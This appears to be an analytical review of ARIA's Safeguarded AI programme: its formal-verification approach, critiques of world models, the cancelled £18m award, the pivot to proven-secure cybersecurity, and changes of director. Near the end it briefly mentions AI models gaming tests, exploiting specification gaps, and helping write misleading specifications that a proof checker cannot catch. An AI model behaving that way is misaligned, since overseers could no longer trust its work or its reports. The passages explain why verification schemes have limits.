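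Alongside the programme, ARIA funded 15 opportunity seeds. At least one was a hedge, since it backed an idea that Dalrymple had called less plausible than building a world model that people understand. It went to Francis Rhys Ward for work on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI to reveal what it knows. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, a guide to the research field, notes that Dalrymple's kind of approach avoids this problem but has to solve another, choosing the concepts in which to describe the world. Other seeds were closer to the programme's own work, three of which went to teams that included leaders of TA1 theory projects.

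Before the tools existed, TA3 began with small projects to find out what users would need from them. One was SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management), led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH. According to ARIA, they interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains. They then built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI. The team is now working with industrial partners on tools that could cut costs and help deliver more drugs on time. This groundwork is useful and may lead to good products, but it does not yet test whether an AI can prove its decisions safe.

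Dalrymple wanted TA3 to choose problems that scientists could already understand, measure and predict, and whose main difficulty was the number of parts involved. That makes sense for a first demonstration, but even complete success in drug supply chains would provide little evidence about his third belief, which concerns much messier parts of the world.

### What discovery changed

Dalrymple came to ARIA's discovery stage with a detailed plan, and the bibliography of his opportunity space cites accounts of it. He had published an early version in December 2022 as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It already included a world model that people could understand, a formal statement of what they wanted, and an AI whose plans had to pass a formally verified check.

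The old plan had a much more ambitious use for these parts. Dalrymple wanted an internationally agreed AI system to act on a global scale and end the period in which AI might cause a catastrophe. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explainer by Kolly and Segerie, compared the plan's world model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games. It reported that Dalrymple expected the model to be one of humanity's largest science projects, though cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider.

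By 2024 he was promising a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The global ambition remained the programme's "most aspirational" goal. In March 2024 he added a note to the 2022 post saying that the thesis had made it largely out of date, but that he still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture.

Public feedback led to further changes. In a revised thesis, Dalrymple moved the first TA3 call from last to second, so that users could shape the tools earlier. He also moved the social scientists, who would study how people should agree on acceptable risks, from TA2 to TA1.

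The most important revision broadened what counted as a guarantee. TA2 would now also accept risk estimates that are sure to become correct only as computing power grows without limit, provided that researchers also trained the system against adversarial cases. This brought in methods that Bengio had been developing and probably made the programme more feasible. It also weakened the guarantee, because such an estimate may still be wrong when someone relies on it.

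None of this changed the central bet. The programme's first workshop, in December 2023, produced new research questions, but the seven that Dalrymple listed were all about how to construct the mathematics, not whether world models could be accurate enough. Discovery seems to have made the idea smaller, more practical and a little looser, but it mainly gave Dalrymple money and collaborators. In a later review, one of the explainer's two authors similarly thought Dalrymple had done far better than expected at winning funding and allies, but worried that after two years there was still no simple prototype, such as the video-game demonstration in the original roadmap.

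### Can a world model be accurate enough?

Suppose demand on the invented grid reaches 115MW on an unusually cold evening. The approved setting guarantees only 112MW, so some homes may lose power. The proof was valid, but it relied on a model that was wrong. The thesis includes software to monitor whether incoming data still fit the model, but a warning helps only if the gas plant can respond in time.

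Critics think this problem could defeat the whole approach, because the world is too complex to model accurately enough for a proof to mean much. Another reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's explainer found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the Large Hadron Collider, and doubted that the method could prove even a robot factory safe.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio and Ammann co-wrote, raises the objection itself and gives three replies. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

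This is correct, but the guarantee can weaken quickly over time. If ε is 1 in 10,000 for each five-minute decision on the grid, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 97% after a day and 42% after 30 days. The real grid may be much safer than this minimum, but the proof can't show that. Engineers would also have to estimate ε from data, because the proof can't supply it, so they would still depend on the kind of evidence that Dalrymple considered too unreliable for certifying powerful AI.

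The second reply is that an AI would have to predict the world well to carry out the complicated plans that people fear. If such an AI is possible, so are accurate models. However, the AI's knowledge might take a form that nobody can audit, and Dalrymple's design depends on human audits. The authors doubted that a model of human behaviour could be both understandable and highly accurate. They suggested listing a range of things people might do and requiring a proof that covers them all. This is safer, but it can be wasteful. If the grid's model had to allow for demand of 130MW, the plant would always have to generate at least 80MW from gas. That could make it harder for TA2's controllers to outperform existing ones, as they were supposed to.

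The authors' last and best reply was that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. An engineer can ask where the figure of 110MW came from, but it is much harder to question an assumption hidden in a neural network's training data. But this supports only the claim that formal models make AI easier to check, which is more modest than the thesis. The original TA2 and TA3 were the parts of the programme designed to find out in practice whether that benefit would justify the cost of building the models.

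## How Safeguarded AI changed course and changed director

DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a public listing of the call dated 27 June 2025, shows that ARIA was looking for a team to receive Safeguarded AI's £18m award. The winner was to set up a non-profit and develop the machine learning that the rest of the programme needed. ARIA had cancelled the competition by the end of November, and by May 2026 the programme had a new goal, a new thesis and a new director.

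### Stopping the £18m award

Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November. Shortly before applications closed, he told Nora Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, Antony Rowstron, that he would probably choose none of the teams. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, and quickly agreed. They then called Gur, who was still chief executive, and he agreed too.

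Dalrymple's reason was that general-purpose AI models would soon have many of the abilities that the £18m was supposed to develop. He pointed to METR, a non-profit that measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete. Although he had built the programme around the arrival of very powerful AI, each of the last four or five leading models had done better than he expected, both in his own judgement and on METR's measurements.

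Ammann later cited newer METR results, an index of model capabilities from the research group Epoch AI, and an Epoch test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. Epoch estimated that the job would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

These results concern software in general, but the programme needed AI that could write proofs. ARIA gave more direct evidence in its 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity*. Researchers had given general-purpose models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, one of the languages for writing such proofs, but on only 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Ammann's open letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes a team that used AI with no special training in theorem proving to translate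 zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

So Dalrymple's forecast has held up well for software, but in all these examples somebody could say precisely what the program should do. TA2, the original machine-learning area, was also supposed to help experts describe systems that are harder to specify, such as a power grid, and to train controllers that could outperform uncertified ones in simulation. Better general models may make both easier, but by cancelling TA2, ARIA gave up its most direct test of whether provably safe AI could compete.

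It also gave up control over who built the AI. ARIA had set strict conditions for the non-profit, but the programme now relies on models other organisations develop for their own purposes. A proof checker will reject a false proof from any of these models, but it can't detect whether an AI has helped to write a misleading specification. One question Ammann says the programme must keep revisiting is whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

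### The cost to applicants

Stopping early spared applicants the last stage of a competition that Dalrymple expected nobody to win, but they had already put work into it. ARIA's £1m for proposal-writing would have covered some of the cost for up to five teams. Anyone who prepared a bid without that money lost the time they spent on it. Bidders also had to find a board and outside funders, so a serious bid probably meant asking many other people for commitments.

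Gur had told the Lords that researchers should be able to trust ARIA not to shift arbitrarily. ARIA had a good reason for this shift, and it had reserved the right to fund nobody. An early revision of the thesis, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024), also warned that the structure of TA2 might change. However, few applicants would have taken that to mean the whole area might disappear just before the deadline.

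The timing is harder to defend than the decision. Dalrymple said that models had been exceeding his expectations for 12 months, so some of the evidence already existed when ARIA advertised the £18m. Even after he came to expect to choose nobody, the competition continued until a colleague happened to ask about it. Rowstron, who had spent more than two decades at Microsoft and had joined ARIA only that June as its first chief technology officer, was useful to have in the conversation. But ARIA can't rely on chance remarks. Its quarterly ratings cover projects it already funds, so they would not have caught a competition that had lost its purpose. A short review halfway through each large call, to decide whether ARIA would still launch it today, might have saved the applicants several weeks.

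ARIA moved the £18m to the programme's tools instead of saving it, so the benefit of acting quickly depends on whether those tools turn out to be worth more than the non-profit would have been.

### From gatekeepers to resilience

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of the original TA3, which would have used AI in physical systems such as energy networks. Teams from the first phase could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

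ARIA said it had designed this work to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI to the public than a general chat service. Users would get the benefits through a gatekeeper, with a guarantee attached. But this would reduce the danger only if people could not easily get the same abilities without a gatekeeper, and ARIA concluded that AI capable of serious harm was becoming openly available.

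In her new thesis, *Programme Thesis v2.0* (2026), Ammann added a second reason, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. In August 2024 ARIA was still developing plans for cooperation, and *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) suggested joint workshops, coordinated funding and information sharing. Ammann may well be right that the prospects have worsened, but she offers little evidence. She refers readers to the November interview for a discussion of the changes, but in it Dalrymple talked about AI progress and did not mention international agreement. Abandoning the gatekeeper strategy was a bigger change than cancelling the £18m award, and it relied much more on the programme team's judgement.

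The two theses differ in these ways:

| | First thesis (2024) | Second thesis (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Show that AI can do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees | Make mathematical modelling and verification much faster and more widely usable, with AI's help |
| How it would reduce risk | Build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers | Make the systems that society depends on harder to break |
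| Role of international agreement | Central to the larger aim | The plan no longer depends on it |
| Source of the AI | A new non-profit with £18m, building on leading models | General-purpose models |
| Technical areas | TA1 scaffolding, TA2 machine learning, TA3 applications | TA1 tooling, TA2 applications |
| First applications | Physical systems | Cybersecurity |

The new plan is easier to carry out because it works without everyone's cooperation. In the game Dalrymple used to argue for the first thesis, a country that chose safe AI ended up with almost nothing if its rival didn't do the same. Under the new plan, a water company that installs provably secure software is safer whatever anyone else does.

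But secure software protects against only some of the dangers in Dalrymple's first thesis, which was about AI that could threaten civilisation. It doesn't make the AI itself safer. Even within cybersecurity, the projects leave out attacks that trick staff, exploit badly configured systems or come through a compromised supplier. ARIA cites estimates that the attacks they do cover account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, which is still an enormous amount of damage.

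Ammann still wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and she hopes that working examples will change what governments and engineers think is achievable. This keeps part of Dalrymple's idea that a demonstration could persuade people, but the programme can now do some good even if it persuades nobody.

### What the toolkit is for

The programme is building open-source software that would let large numbers of AI agents write code, models and proofs together, and let people check the important parts. Dalrymple originally intended the tools mainly for AI that controls physical equipment. They should now also work for ordinary software, computer chips and scientific models.

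His leading example in November was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send commands over dedicated wires, and many of those connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. Suppose a water company wants to protect the link between its control room and a pumping station. With the finished toolkit, the work might go like this:

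1. Engineers and an AI write a specification together. The firewall may pass a command to the pump only if the command is correctly formed and carries the control room's digital signature.
2. AI agents write the firewall's code and search for a proof that it obeys this rule for every possible series of messages. Many agents can try different approaches at once.
3. A small, trusted program checks each proof. The shared database accepts a result only if its proof passes, so other agents can safely build on it.
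4. The engineers review the specification and its assumptions, using software that looks for cases they may have missed.

The engineers' review matters because the firewall can be proved to meet its specification and still be unsafe. An attacker could record a genuine command to open a valve and send it again the next day. The copy is correctly formed and carries a valid signature, so the firewall would let it through, as specified. The engineers would have to add a rule that the firewall passes each command only once.

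Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will train their models on tasks like this. An AI that learns to code by passing tests may find ways to pass them without solving the problem, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Models trained on these tasks would also be better at using the toolkit. The plan is sensible, but an AI could still exploit a gap in the specification, as the attacker does with the recorded command.

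The tooling area keeps the four parts it had under Dalrymple. TA1.1 develops a common mathematical language for describing very different systems, TA1.2 builds the database and checker, TA1.3 designs ways for people to direct and audit the agents' work, and TA1.4 studies who should decide what counts as safe enough. Ammann compares the project, at its most ambitious, to the relational model, the 1970 theory behind SQL databases. That is a lot to deliver by the end of 2027, when the programme finishes. ARIA had allocated all the tooling money by May 2026. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several of the original theory projects as closed, though most of the others are still active.

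### The cybersecurity projects

ARIA opened its call on 20 May 2026 and accepted the first applications until 1 July. It offered £20m for three to six "Blue Teams", which build secure software and prove it correct, and one independent "Red Team", which tries to break it. Each Blue Team would get about £2.5m to £3.5m, mostly to pay for two to four people and a lot of computing.

The teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and proving a component, the Red Team attacks it for a week, and the teams use the last week to study the results and agree a new target with ARIA. One suggested target was the part of an SSH server that handles incoming connections and logins. Administrators use SSH to control servers remotely, and a single bug there can expose millions of machines.

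The Red Team clearly comes from DARPA's HACMS, and it improves on the first thesis because outsiders can tell whether an attack succeeded much more easily than they can judge a new branch of mathematics. The attackers get one week, compared with six in HACMS, but they can watch the software being built and try again every cycle. The frequent changes of target keep the work close to the limit of what AI can do, but they also leave the projects without a fixed final test that anyone could use to judge whether the £20m was well spent.

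Ammann encouraged applicants to use whatever AI and tools they could get. If the teams succeed, they will therefore have shown that AI can make verification practical, but not necessarily that ARIA needed to spend so much on its own toolkit. ARIA could learn more by asking some teams to compare its tools with the alternatives on the same component.

ARIA's *Insights* page now reports £22m for eight projects, slightly more than the call offered. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also kept the call open for further Blue Teams, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing gave 31 October as the next cut-off. The original document said that ARIA would review these later applications about once a month, but it now reviews them quarterly. This change is much smaller than cancelling a competition, but it matters to a small team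 deciding whether to wait.

### A new director and a new home

By the end of April 2026, Dalrymple had handed the programme to Ammann and become its technical adviser. He had led it for almost three years. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) gives the usual appointment as three years, with a possible two-year extension. Gur had expected the first directors to stay until at least spring 2027.

ARIA presented the handover as an example of its model working well, because it wants programmes to outlive their founders and new directors to bring fresh ideas. The first part is convincing, since the tooling contracts continued unchanged and Ammann published a full thesis within weeks. The second is less convincing, because Ammann was not new to the programme. She had announced in *New executive team and board PIBBSS* that she was leaving as director of that research organisation to become Dalrymple's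 technical specialist. She had also co-written a defence of his approach and taken part in the conversation that ended the £18m competition.

That made her very well suited to keep the programme running, but less likely to question its foundations. The major changes of direction also began under Dalrymple, so they are evidence that a director can change his mind, but not that a successor will change a programme she inherits. ARIA's model would face a harder test if an outsider took over a programme and had to decide whether to continue it.

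Dalrymple's programme, Safeguarded AI, outlasted his opportunity space, Mathematics for Safe AI. In August 2026 ARIA moved the programme to Trust Everything, Everywhere, a space that another director, Alex Obadia, had created. Obadia's own programme, Scaling Trust, aims to let AI agents negotiate with one another and check one another's claims. Obadia and Ammann published the second version of the space, *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2026), on 3 August.

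ARIA attributed the move to "an evolution of our research portfolio", which explains little. The two programmes fit together, since a proof is most useful when another organisation can check it without trusting whoever produced it. ARIA also said that Dalrymple's beliefs still held, that the new space would continue the old one's full remit and that the move affected no active funding. The move therefore probably made little practical difference to creators. It could matter more when ARIA chooses its next programmes, because no space is now devoted solely to Dalrymple's argument.

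By contrast, ARIA reported in July 2026 that it had paused work on the first programme in its Collective Flourishing space while Nicole Wheeler, who was developing it, was on extended leave. The programme was on tools to help institutions and communities think through complex decisions together.

When Dalrymple stepped down, Safeguarded AI had a published thesis, funded teams and a colleague who had helped run it from the beginning. Wheeler's programme was still taking shape, so a replacement would have inherited much less and might well have designed something else. Waiting for her is reasonable, and it is less disruptive than pausing a programme with dozens of researchers already at work. But it means an entire field on ARIA's list can stop because one person is away.
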